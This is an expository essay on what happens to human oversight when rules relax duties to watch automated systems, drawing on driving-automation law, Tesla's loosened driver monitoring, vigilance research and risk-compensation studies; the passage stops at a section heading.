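# What happens to human oversight when rules let people stop watching an automated system

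## Duties to watch, and how rules relax them

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person monitors it and can correct it when it goes wrong. For example, a driver watches the road while the car steers, a radiologist reads a scan that a program has already analyzed, and a civil servant signs a decision that software has drafted. Laws, safety regulations and employers' rules often require this oversight, usually because whoever wrote them did not trust the machine alone.

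As automated systems improve, having a person watch them begins to look wasteful. Regulators and companies in driving, aviation, medicine and content moderation have therefore let people do less, or have considered it. They seldom remove the person entirely. A driver may look away from the road but must take the wheel when a signal sounds. A moderator no longer sees each post before the system removes it but still hears the author's appeal. Supporters of these changes argue that people did the old job poorly and that theimproved system more than compensates for the reduced oversight. Critics reply that the remaining job is harder than it looks, and that the person doing it will fail at the same moment the system does.

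### Five kinds of duty

A *duty of vigilance* is an obligation, in law, regulation or workplace rules, to watch a process, check its results or stand ready to intervene. Watching continuously is the most demanding kind, because the watcher has to notice trouble unprompted. Standing ready is less demanding, because the person may do other things until a signal requires a response. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2022), which proposed a legal framework for self-driving cars in Britain, illustrates the difference with an example from the car industry's own standard, in which a person can become aware of a fire alarm or a ringing telephone without having monitored it.

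A second checker repeats or observes someone else's work, as the co-pilot does in an airliner. A reviewer must approve each decision before it takes effect. A person who hears appeals looks at a decision only afterwards, and only if someone objects.

Duties to watch differ importantly in what happens when the human does nothing. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a classification of human roles in AI systems, Baum and Laux (2026) call a person whose approval is necessary a "gate", and a person who can stop or change an otherwise automatic process a "switch". The process halts if the gate is absent but continues if the switch is. The two duties can be worded very similarly. On one step of an older scale of automation, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves; on the next, the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. Moving a rule from the first step to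 the second makes silence count as consent rather than refusal, though an official drafting the rule might see only a small saving of time.

A *relaxation* is a change of rule that removes, narrows or thins out a duty of vigilance because automation is present. It can take any of these forms:

- Abolish the duty: a driverless taxi carries passengers, and nobody on board has to watch the road.
- Replace watching with readiness: the driver may read or text but must take over on request.
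- Cut the number of watchers: one pilot sits in a cockpit where the rule used to demand two.
- Review only selected cases: software ranks screening mammograms by risk, and only the suspicious ones get two human readers.
- Review only on complaint: a platform deletes posts automatically, and a person looks again if the user appeals, as EU law entitles users to do.

All of these except outright abolition leave a *residual duty*, meaning whatever the human must still do after the relaxation.

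### The driving automation levels

Much of the evidence comes from cars, where engineers and lawyers share a scale of six levels defined in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 0 the human does all the driving, and at Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed. At Level 2, *partial automation*, the car handles both, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, *conditional automation*, the car drives itself within set limits, and the driver may look away but must take over on request. A Level 4 car also drives itself only in certain conditions, but it can bring itself to a safe state if nobody responds. A Level 5 car can drive wherever a competent human could. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission point out that the levels describe what the designers intended and do not certify that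 the car passed any test. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, found that the scale is still the most widely used despite complaints that it is unclear, and that a clearly better one is hard to devise.

### Who relaxes the duty

A legislature or a treaty can openly relax the duty to watch. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. The British Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1* (2021) describes an amendment that treats this requirement as satisfied while the vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with technical regulations and with domestic law on its use. The amendment took effect on 14 July 2022, according to *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis*, an entry in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. The Department for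 Transport regarded the new article as only a clarification, because Britain held that the old text already left enough room for automated vehicles. So people can disagree about whether a given text relaxes anything. National laws, such as the 2017 German law that admitted Level 3 cars, determine what the person in the driving seat may do while the system is driving.

Elsewhere, a regulator makes the decision by approving particular systems. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Under rules like these, the duty to watch ends only for approved vehicles.

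Companies can loosen a duty in practice without a change in the law. In December 2025 a user asked Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, whether drivers could text while the company's Full Self-Driving software was running. "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes," Musk replied, as Fortune (2025) reported. Fortune noted that the manual for Tesla's Model Y still told drivers not to use handheld devices with the company's simpler Autopilot features. Electrek, a trade publication, wrote that Tesla had relaxed its monitoring of drivers without reclassifying the software as Level 3 or 4, which would have made the company responsible for the car under certain conditions. The driver therefore kept both the legal duty and the risk. Tesla's message still differed from its fine print in 2026. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, reported that the fine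 print required the 93-year-old in a Tesla advertisement to watch the road.

Users sometimes stop watching even though no rule has changed. *Musk promotes blatant Tesla FSD misuse as crash lawyers rejoice* (Lambert, 2026) describes a video in which a 98-year-old driver admits to not watching the road with the system on. This behavior can produce the same inattention as a relaxed rule, and a company that applauds it blurs the line between its customers' habits and its own policy. One anecdote does not show how common the habit is, and heavy use does not prove inattention. The drivers in TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) may still be watching the road.

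### Oversight on paper and oversight in fact

A *formal oversight requirement* is a written rule that a human must supervise, review or be able to override an automated system. Oversight is *effective* when the human detects and corrects a useful share of the system's errors, and *nominal* when it satisfies the rule but the human detects and corrects few or none.

Two European laws show how much a rule's wording can matter. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". Baum and Laux argue that, read literally, this restriction depends on whether a human took part, and someone who clicks "approve" on every case has taken part. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, which Baum and Laux read as requiring preparation and a real capacity to intervene.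 They conclude that a well-prepared person who watches the process and can stop it may protect people better than someone whose approval is required but perfunctory. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum, Biewer and colleagues, 2024) compares the Act's requirements with its own conditions for effective oversight, which include understanding the system and having the power to influence it.

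*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways an inspector can find out which sort of oversight an organisation has. The first is a checklist that covers whether the overseer knows about the tendency to overtrust such systems, whether the overseer has had training, and whether there is a stop button. An organisation could meet every item on the checklist even if its overseers catch no bad outputs. The second is an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set time and the inspector records whether they spot bad outputs and override them correctly.

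In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues (2026) define effective oversight as oversight that reduces how often harms occur and how severe they are, taking into account the risks that human intervention itself introduces. An overseer who corrects half the system's mistakes but overrules an equal number of sound decisions would score well on error detection but might not reduce harm at all.

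### Separating the rule from the machine

Suppose a country allows a new automated car, lets its drivers look away, and sees fewer crashes. The fall does not show that looking away is harmless, because the machine and the rule changed together. Separating their effects requires comparing four situations. The invented figures below are crashes per billion kilometres.

| | Duty to watch kept | Duty to watch relaxed |
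|---|---|---|
| **Automation absent** | Ordinary driving: 100 | Looking away from an ordinary car: no figure |
| **Automation present** | The automated car, driver must watch: 40 | The same car, driver may look away: 60 |

A before-and-after study compares 100 with 60 and reports a success, which is correct if the alternative is the past. But automation alone would have brought the figure down to 40, and relaxing the rule added 20. If the two lower figures were reversed, the relaxation would have helped. This is also possible, for instance if half-attentive drivers tend to grab the wheel at the wrong moment. The before-and-after study could not show whether the relaxation helped or hurt.

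The lower left cell, the same machine with the duty still in force, is usually missing. Rule-makers tend to relax the duty in the same step that admits the machine, so nobody runs it at scale under the old obligation. Level 2 cars are a poor substitute because they carry a different system and people may use them on different roads and at different speeds. The upper right cell is also empty, but a regulator deciding whether to relax a duty for an automated car doesn't need it.

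A company that loosens its monitoring through a software update comes closer to filling the whole bottom row, because the same owners drive the same cars before and after. But the update may also change how well the car drives. And if many drivers ignored the old rule, comparing the two periods will show little effect from changing it, however much attention itself matters.

### The erosion argument

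The worry about relaxation is really a chain of claims, and some links have much better support than others. Set out in order, it runs:

1. People watch a reliable machine poorly, even when a rule obliges them to watch.
2. Permission to stop watching lowers their attention further, or they spend the added safety on riskier conduct.
3. A person who has disengaged performs the residual duty badly.
4. The skill and the staff that the residual duty needs decline.
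5. The organisation still meets the formal requirement on paper, so the loss goes unnoticed.

*Conclusion:* oversight erodes, and safety suffers unless the need for intervention shrinks faster.

The least controversial of these points is that people watch poorly even when they are required to. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission refer to a "robust body" of research showing that people find it harder to monitor a task passively than to take an active part in it. Respondents to their consultation called this the "problem of passivity". Baum and Laux write that automation often leaves the human with a more demanding role and less practice for it, a related point they trace to *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge.

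Under the SAE standard, the user of a Level 3 car is expected to respond to a burst tyre by steering onto the shoulder, even without a warning from the system. The two commissions thought this unrealistic for people who had disengaged from driving. Incidents involving burst tyres killed 612 people in the United States in 2019, and even fully engaged drivers often mishandle a burst tyre. This evidence is indirect because it concerns people who were already driving, but someone looking up from a film is unlikely to do better.

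The skill that declines may be judgment rather than manual ability. Baum and Laux imagine an intensive care clinician whose sense of which patients are in danger has formed over years around a warning system's alerts. The clinician can still override the system, but judges it using ideas learned from it, and so will tend to miss the same dangers.

A serious argument for relaxing duties to watch is that a duty people cannot perform protects nobody and gives the manufacturer someone to blame. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission feared this would happen if rules required a disengaged user to notice emergency vehicles or other outside events. They recommended that a car should count as self-driving only if it is safe without human monitoring, and that, as far as the driving goes, the person in the seat should have to respond only to a clear and timely signal. Relaxing the duty on those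 terms gives up watching that was probably nominal already, and requires a better machine in exchange. Premises 1 and 2 then give little reason to object, and the argument depends on how well people respond to the signal.

### The break-even condition

How much better must the machine be? A rough answer needs only one multiplication:

harm = *f* × *m*

Here *f* is how often the machine needs help, and *m* is the chance that help fails to come. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, use the same product for test cars with a human supervisor. The rate of failures that reach the road includes the machine's failure rate multiplied by the rate at which the supervisor fails to deal with those failures.

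In an invented example, a car needs help 10 times per million kilometres (*f*), and a driver who must watch has a 0.2 chance (*m*) of failing to give it, so 2 failures per million kilometres go uncorrected. A new rule lets the driver look away, and *m* rises to 0.8. To keep the harm at 2, *f* must fall to 2.5. In general, *f* must fall to its old value multiplied by the old *m* and divided by the new *m*. If the engineers have only halved *f*, to 5, then 4 failures go uncorrected, which is double the original harm, even though the company can truthfully advertise the car as twice as reliable.

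Since *m* cannot exceed 1, the harm any relaxation can do is limited in this calculation. Dismissing a watcher who misses 20% of failures requires a machine that fails 80% less often to compensate, while dismissing one who misses 80% requires only 20% fewer failures. This creates a tension in the erosion argument, because the worse people watch when required to, the less oversight a relaxation can remove. The argument is therefore strongest where the old duty worked fairly well.

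The formula treats all failures as equally severe. It also leaves out the harm people cause by intervening wrongly, which would fall if they intervened less. Because the formula gives a rate per kilometre, total harm can rise even at the break-even point if permission to look away leads people to drive further.

A more awkward problem is that *f* and *m* are not independent. Koopman and Osyk stress that supervision becomes harder as the machine matures, because human performance varies nonlinearly with the failure rate. If *f* halves from 10 to 5 but boredom alone, with no change in the rules, raises *m* from 0.2 to 0.3, harm falls by a quarter instead of half. The dangerous period is when failures are still frequent enough to matter but too rare to keep anyone alert.

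## How well people watch when they are still required to

Working out how much oversight is lost when a rule is relaxed requires knowing how well people watch while the rule still applies. Psychologists have measured something close to this baseline since the 1940s. More recently, traffic researchers have recorded what drivers do in partially automated cars, where the duty to watch has not been relaxed.

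### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrew hunted German submarines over the Bay of Biscay by watching radar screens for small blips. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a research review from the US National Academies, reports that the operators had extensive training and good reason to care, but missed more blips the longer they watched. They worked eight-hour shifts, according to a short history of the subject by Noyes. The Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to find how long a watch should last.

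Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes a test in which a six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface, one step each second. Volunteers had to report when it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

Detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more gradually over the rest of the two hours. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals the *vigilance decrement*. In later experiments with many kinds of task, the decline was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. Mackworth's volunteers recovered fully after their break.

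Telling the volunteers what was at stake did not improve their performance. Mackworth tried this in one version of the test, where a second display showed an aircraft entering a danger zone and he warned them to expect more signals then. In another version, they had to listen for a telephone call while they watched. This made them worse overall, but their performance rose sharply when the call came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, attribute the improvement to the interruption rather than the urging. By their account, Mackworth found that a phone call, a break or feedback on results could reduce or remove the decrement, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, and a legal duty to watch does only that if nothing else backs it.

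It is debatable how closely Mackworth's clock test resembles driving. When researchers gave people between 6 and 36 sources to monitor at once, performance barely declined even over several hours, although people missed signals throughout. In another experiment, with three displays, performance declined from the first signal. A motorway with other traffic on it might resemble either experiment. People also detect rarer signals less accurately. Mackworth's volunteers saw a signal every 100 seconds on average, whereas a good automated car may go for days without needing help, so in this respect the laboratory results probably overstate how well people would watch the car.

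### Seeing less, or hesitating more

Psychologists still dispute what it is that declines. Signal detection theory, which they began applying to the problem in the early 1960s, separates two reasons for missing a signal. The watcher may have become worse at telling signals from everything else, or may have become more reluctant to report one. The theory measures the first, called sensitivity, as

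d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

where *H* is the share of real signals that the watcher reports, *F* is the share of non-signals that the watcher reports by mistake, and z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Suppose someone starts a watch by catching 80% of signals and raising false alarms on 5% of non-signals, which gives a d′ of about 2.5. An hour later the same person catches only 60%. If false alarms have fallen too, to about 1.3%, then d′ is still 2.5: the watcher sees as well as before but wants stronger evidence before speaking up. If false alarms have stayed at 5%, d′ has dropped to 1.9, and the watcher really does see less.

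Two papers from 1963 disagreed about why vigilance declines. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed it to growing caution, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate take seriously a third possibility, that people temporarily stop attending because they look away, daydream or doze. During such a lapse a person makes neither correct nor false reports, so the resulting statistics are hard to distinguish from those produced by a mixture of caution and lost sensitivity. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues note in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) that the most recent studies consistently find growing caution and lapses, but differ on whether sensitivity falls.

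A camera can help enforce a duty to watch by detecting when a driver's eyes have left the road, but it is much less useful when a driver sees the car drift and waits a second too long to find out whether it will correct itself.

### Trusting a machine that is usually right

Mackworth's volunteers mostly had one task, whereas people who supervise automation often have several, and the machine is there so that they can do the others. *Automation complacency* means checking a machine less than its real error rate warrants because it has usually been right.

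The psychologist Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues produced the standard demonstration in 1993. Volunteers in a simplified flight simulation steered a cursor onto a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. When the system failed to correct a fault, the volunteers had to notice and step in. They caught far fewer of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. When the gauges were their only task, they caught failures very well under either condition. So the volunteers were able to see the failures, but the other tasks drew their attention away.

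Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the studies that followed and concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. This also explains why people monitor a more reliable machine less well. Each look at a gauge that is almost always right takes time away from the cursor or the fuel, and the more reliable the system, the less often a look reveals a failure. Checking less often is sensible up to a point, and somebody who misses a failure because they rarely check a very good machine may have divided their attention about as well as anyone could. A missed failure does not by itself prove complacency, which is a reason for caution about investigators who use the word after every crash.

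*Automation bias*, unlike complacency, means following a machine's wrong advice or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. A driver who stops looking at the lane markings because the car has held its lane for months is complacent and fails to collect the evidence. A doctor who looks carefully at a scan, sees a shadow, and dismisses it because the software left it unmarked shows automation bias, giving too little weight to evidence already collected. The two overlap in practice, since a doctor may also skim an unmarked scan, and Parasuraman and Manzey treat them as related results of how people allocate attention.

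Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented bias. Older vigilance research offers a little more hope for one kind of training. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people who first practice with frequent signals do better even when signals become rare. In one experiment, volunteers practiced over several hundred trials until detection became automatic, and their performance then held steady for the whole session. A driver who had seen a car fail fifty times in a simulator might therefore monitor it better than one who had watched a warning video. But the volunteers in that experiment knew what they were looking for, and an automated car can go wrong in ways that its driver has never practiced.

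### Drivers who must still watch

These laboratory findings are relevant to drivers who use partial automation, because the law still requires them to watch. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has studied what these drivers do over weeks of ordinary use.

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, observed 29 people over four weeks. The drivers could use no automation, adaptive cruise control alone, or Pilot Assist, a Volvo system that adds continuous lane centering. The researchers recorded how often drivers used their eyes and hands for another task, such as using a phone, or took both hands off the wheel. By the third and fourth weeks, the odds of drivers doing either were higher with Pilot Assist than in manual driving. In two of the three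 groups, those odds had also risen since the first two weeks. The third group unexpectedly behaved this way from the start. The researchers suggest that these drivers spent much of their time on roads where the system performs well, and so learned sooner that they could do this without consequences.

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025), a study from the same institute, followed 14 people with no experience of partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot for a month. When the car detected inattention, it issued a reminder, escalated if the driver did not respond, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of the system. Over the month, drivers responded to reminders faster, so fewer sequences escalated. But they also spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things, which triggered more first reminders. The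 group had 16 lockouts in total, which became less frequent over time.

The drivers learned how long they could look away before the car alerted them, and how to stop the alert. Mueller and colleagues conclude that people learn a system's limits, so strong safeguards could encourage safer behavior. The data also support a more pessimistic reading, because the drivers got better at meeting the monitor's requirements while watching the road less.

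In the AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (2023), researchers trained 30 people on one of five cars with Level 2 automation and tested them on two stretches of highway, one more demanding than the other. The main measure was a detection response task, in which drivers respond to a small repeated signal while driving. Slow or missed responses indicate that driving is taking more mental effort. Workload rose when drivers switched the automation on, though it should have fallen if automation simply lulled them. The researchers suggest that new users may have been paying more attention to the road than they did in manual driving.

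The participants then took the cars home for six to eight weeks. When they came back for a second test, they paid less attention to driving under automation than before, at least on the easier road. During those weeks they used the automation more than 70% of the time, and the cars issued warnings increasingly often. In surveys, the drivers said they had grown more comfortable using the automation without monitoring it closely.

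Timing therefore explains much of the conflict with the IIHS studies. People who are new to a machine that steers itself watch it nervously, and the AAA Foundation's first test studied people at that stage. The IIHS trials and the AAA Foundation's second test ran long enough for the nervousness to wear off. The kind of road also matters. Hemmerich and colleagues contrast a long, straight and nearly empty highway, where a driver seldom has to respond to anything, with city traffic at rush hour. Vigilance, as they use the term, applies to the highway, which is also where attention fell.

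The measure may account for part of the disagreement. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose that a person's attentional capacity shrinks when the workload is lighter, so an underemployed driver does not have spare attention. If so, a driver could respond slowly to the test signal either because they are busy supervising the car or because their capacity has shrunk from having little to do. The AAA Foundation study also recorded brain activity, which might have distinguished the two, but those recordings were less sensitive than the response task and did not show the same pattern.

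The studies still disagree about whether automation increases distraction. In the IIHS study, Reagan and colleagues found more distraction with automation on than off. In the AAA Foundation study, drivers did more unrelated things as the weeks passed, but this trend did not differ between automated and manual driving, and the researchers thought people might have grown comfortable in those particular cars. That study used control conditions to separate the effect of automation from those of roads, weather and traffic. Drivers prefer to switch these systems on when driving is easy, which is also when they would be most tempted to pick up a phone in any car. Some of the gap that the IIHS measured may therefore be due to easier driving conditions.

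The three studies followed 73 drivers in total, so their findings are imprecise. They also measured attention rather than missed failures, and a driver can glance away without missing one. The studies give good reason to think that *m*, the chance that help fails to come, rises over the first weeks of use without any change in the rules, but they don't provide an estimate of it.

### Making drivers keep the duty

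If instructions do not keep people watching, the alternative is to check on them. A car can sense whether the driver's hands are on the steering wheel, or use a camera to follow the driver's eyes and look for a phone, and then remind the driver to pay attention. These reminders also provide interruption and feedback, which both worked in Mackworth's laboratory. When a manufacturer weakens the reminders, the driver still has a legal duty to watch but can ignore it more easily.

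Tesla relaxed its requirement that drivers watch the road in late 2025. Rogelberg's *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text* (2025) reports that at the company's annual meeting in November, Musk conceded that the car was "a little strict about keeping eyes on the road" and said that Tesla would look at its safety statistics and then "allow you to text and drive essentially". Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Tells Tesla Owners To Text And Drive* recounts that in early December an owner wrote online that the new version of Full Self-Driving had given no warning when the owner looked at a phone, and Musk replied that texting was fine depending on traffic. Teslarati's *We tested Tesla Full Self-Driving's ability to let you text and drive* (2025) describes a single road test in which the alerts varied with congestion and told the driver to look up in heavy traffic.

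Texting while driving remained illegal in nearly every American state, as Rogelberg noted, and drivers were still liable.

Musk defends the change by arguing that people text anyway, and that it is better for them to do it with the software on than off (Sherman, 2025, *Is texting behind the wheel of a self-driving Tesla crazy?*). Tesla says that cars using the software have seven times fewer major collisions.

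Musk's argument could be right, depending on how much strict warnings reduce texting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk per kilometre is 1 for an attentive driver with the software on, 4 for a texting driver with it on, and 10 for a texting driver with it off. Suppose also that under strict warnings people text for 5% of their driving and switch the software off to do so. Average risk is then 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.45. If Tesla drops the warnings and people text exactly as much as before, but with the software on, risk falls to 1.15. If they text more because it is allowed, the benefit shrinks, and it disappears once texting triples to 15% of their driving. The answer would change if strict warnings led many people to put the phone away instead of switching the software off.

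Tesla has not published the data needed to fill in the real numbers. Experts told Sherman that the company does not share its collision data for outside review or provide a proper comparison. Alexandra Mueller, the IIHS scientist who led the Autopilot study, had a more basic objection. She told Rogelberg that engineers assessed these systems as support for a driver who is paying attention, so if the driver stops, "all your safety assessments on the technology don't apply anymore". A good record while drivers are required to watch therefore cannot stand in for the missing record of what happens when they are not.

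Drivers differ in their willingness to look at a phone on the road. One Texas owner told Sherman that he admired the software but that staring at a phone on the highway "seems crazy to me". A New Jersey owner, who uses an enhanced version of the older Autopilot, said he often checks his texts on the highway despite dashboard warnings and a recent near-accident. The warnings already had little effect on him, so removing them would change little.

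The crashes reported since then do not settle the matter. On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3, reportedly with a driver assistance system on, hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) adds that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator, has opened nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes since 2016. That total covers many years and several generations of software, and without the distance driven it cannot show whether the risk rose after December. Also, not every such crash involves a driver who failed to watch. In July, federal investigators confirmed that the driver in a fatal crash had overridden Full Self-Driving, according to Campbell's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026). If the override caused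 the crash, closer monitoring of the driver's eyes might not have prevented it. Sleeping drivers are a clearer case of a duty that nobody is enforcing. In September a Democratic member of Congress called on the regulator to act, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

American regulators have not clearly said how far a carmaker must go to keep drivers attentive, so courts have begun to decide. In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a fatal crash in 2019, partly because it found that the company had done too little to monitor drivers' attention. Tesla appealed, blaming the crash on a reckless driver.

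Since July 2026, all new cars sold in the European Union must have a system that warns distracted drivers, which in practice means cameras and sensors in the cabin, according to Shu (2026), in *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars*. The rule covers ordinary cars as well as partly automated ones. It is compatible with remarks made in the same week by the head of the American regulator, who questioned whether driverless cars need manual controls, although Popa (2026), in *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars*, presents the two as opposite bets. A car with no driver has nobody to monitor, so a regulator could sensibly drop the steering wheel there and still require a camera wherever a person has to watch. Tesla's approach contrasts more sharply with the European rule, because the company relaxed its warnings in cars whose drivers still had to watch.

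Whether the European warnings will make drivers watch more closely depends on how drivers adapt to them. The cars in the Autopilot study also warned the 14 participants when they were inattentive, and within a month the participants had learned to respond quickly and look away again.

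## Whether people spend added safety on added risk

The drivers in the month-long studies watched the road less as the weeks went by, but nothing suggests that they wanted to drive more dangerously. Other drivers may know how much a car protects them and drive faster because of it. Taking more risk because one feels better protected is called *risk compensation*. It is one kind of *behavioral adaptation*, which includes any response to a safety measure that its designers did not intend. If relaxing a duty to watch leads to risk compensation, the machine has to make up for the extra risk as well as the lost watching.

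### Different ways to become less careful

Suppose a carmaker adds automatic emergency braking, and a driver then follows other cars more closely. This is risk compensation if the driver decides that a shorter gap is now safe enough. A complacent driver makes no such decision, but has stopped checking the gap because the car has always braked in time. Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else will bear the loss, as a driver might when an insurer will pay for the damage. *On the road again*, a paper on minimum car insurance and traffic deaths, describes two remedies that economists have proposed, which are leaving part of the loss with the insured person and monitoring that person more closely.

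A driver might also watch the car in front less in order to watch the pavement for children, which could make the whole trip safer.

The differences matter when a regulator picks a remedy. Making drivers liable for crashes should deter someone who has weighed the risks and chosen a shorter gap, but it will have much less effect on a complacent driver who has not noticed that the gap has shrunk.

### Peltzman's driver

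The economist Sam Peltzman gave the best-known account of risk compensation in a 1975 paper, *The effects of automobile safety regulation*. American rules had required seat belts and other safety devices in new cars since 1966, and Peltzman wanted to know how many lives they had saved. His model treats driving as a trade between getting somewhere quickly and avoiding a crash:

1. A driver goes faster until a little more speed would cost as much in expected harm as it gains in time.
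2. A safety device makes each crash less harmful, so a little more speed now costs less.
3. The driver speeds up until the gain and the cost balance again.
4. Crashes become more frequent but less deadly, so deaths among people in cars may fall, stay level or even rise.
5. Pedestrians face more crashes and get no protection from the device.

In symbols, the driver picks the speed *s* that maximizes *B*(*s*) − *p*(*s*)*L*, where *B* is the benefit of speed, *p* the probability of a crash and *L* the loss if one happens. At the best speed, *B*′(*s*) = *p*′(*s*)*L*. A seat belt lowers *L*, which makes the right-hand side smaller, so the driver speeds up until the two sides are equal again.

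The driver in this model makes no mistake in giving up some of the added safety for quicker trips, which the driver prefers. The objection comes from everyone else on the road.

### Measuring the offset

Researchers can express how much of a safety gain people use up as

offset = 1 − (observed risk reduction ÷ engineered reduction)

The engineered reduction is what a device would achieve if nobody changed their behavior. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 crashes a year kill 100 people in cars, and a new device makes each crash 30% less deadly. If people drove as before, 70 would die. If they drive faster and crashes rise to 1,257, 88 die. The observed reduction is then 12%, so the offset, the share of the engineered reduction lost to faster driving, is 1 − 12/30, or 60%. The number of pedestrians hit may also rise by about a quarter.

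Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a chapter from the book *Traffic Safety and the Driver*, uses the same quantity with the sign reversed and sorts two dozen safety changes by it. These examples come from there:

| Offset | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | People become more careful, and risk falls further than engineers predicted | Possibly the American 55 mph limit of 1974, after which crashes also fell on roads it did not cover |
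| 0 | People do not change their behavior | Protective beams hidden inside car doors |
| Between 0 and 1 | People use up part of the gain | Studded tyres in Sweden: drivers took a curve faster but still had a larger safety margin |
| 1 | People use up the whole gain | Traffic signals, which changed the types of crashes but not their number |
| Above 1 | The measure backfires | Painted crosswalks, where cars hit about twice as many pedestrians relative to the number crossing |

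The crosswalk figure may have another explanation, since cities have more reason to paint crosswalks where crossing is already dangerous.

The size of an offset also depends on the engineers' prediction. If they overestimate how many deaths a device can prevent, the shortfall looks the same as if drivers had taken more risks. If the device in the invented example could really have prevented only 15% of deaths, the same 12% fall would mean an offset of 20%.

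### What remained of Peltzman's result

Engineering studies implied that American road deaths would have been 20% higher without the required safety devices. Peltzman concluded that the offset to this benefit was "virtually complete". In his account, the regulations had saved some people in cars but had led to more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal accidents.

*A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) attributed this result to unsuitable death rates and proxy measures. A corrected version of the model that accounted for cars and motorcycles separately showed that regulation had reduced deaths and had not affected pedestrian deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation in year-by-year figures, but the engineering effects appeared to "swamp" it.

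Seat-belt laws allowed a better test, because American states passed them at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) used data on belt use from every US jurisdiction. It found that belts saved lives, though significantly fewer than the federal regulator's estimate implied, and found no significant evidence that belted drivers become careless. So a safety measure can save fewer lives than predicted even when drivers don't respond by taking more risks. One possible reason is that the first people to obey a belt law are cautious drivers, who seldom crash anyway. The 1991 chapter had estimated the offset for compulsory belts at between about −0.2 and 0.1, and suggested that fastening a belt might remind people that they could crash.

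Peltzman has since called his own study "a primitive piece of work" that he would ask an undergraduate to redo. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, an interview with his university's business school, he says his critics accept the theory and dispute only the size of the response in particular cases.

How much drivers offset a safety improvement by taking more risk seems to depend on what they can feel. Science Serving Society describes an experiment in which people sat in a stationary car and chose the last moment at which they would cross in front of an approaching one. Experimenters could restrict the stationary car's acceleration. Full acceleration gave drivers an extra 0.50 seconds of safety margin, but they used up 0.37 seconds (74%) of it by accepting shorter gaps. Better brakes, headlights and grip also change how a car feels, so drivers may respond to them too. Seat belts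 change only what happens in a crash, which most drivers consider unlikely.

Racing drivers are an exception. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. The drivers responded especially strongly when crashes became less deadly, as Peltzman's model predicts. Unlike commuters, they had reason to recalculate, because death was a real prospect and they gained a great deal by going slightly faster.

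### Wilde's thermostat

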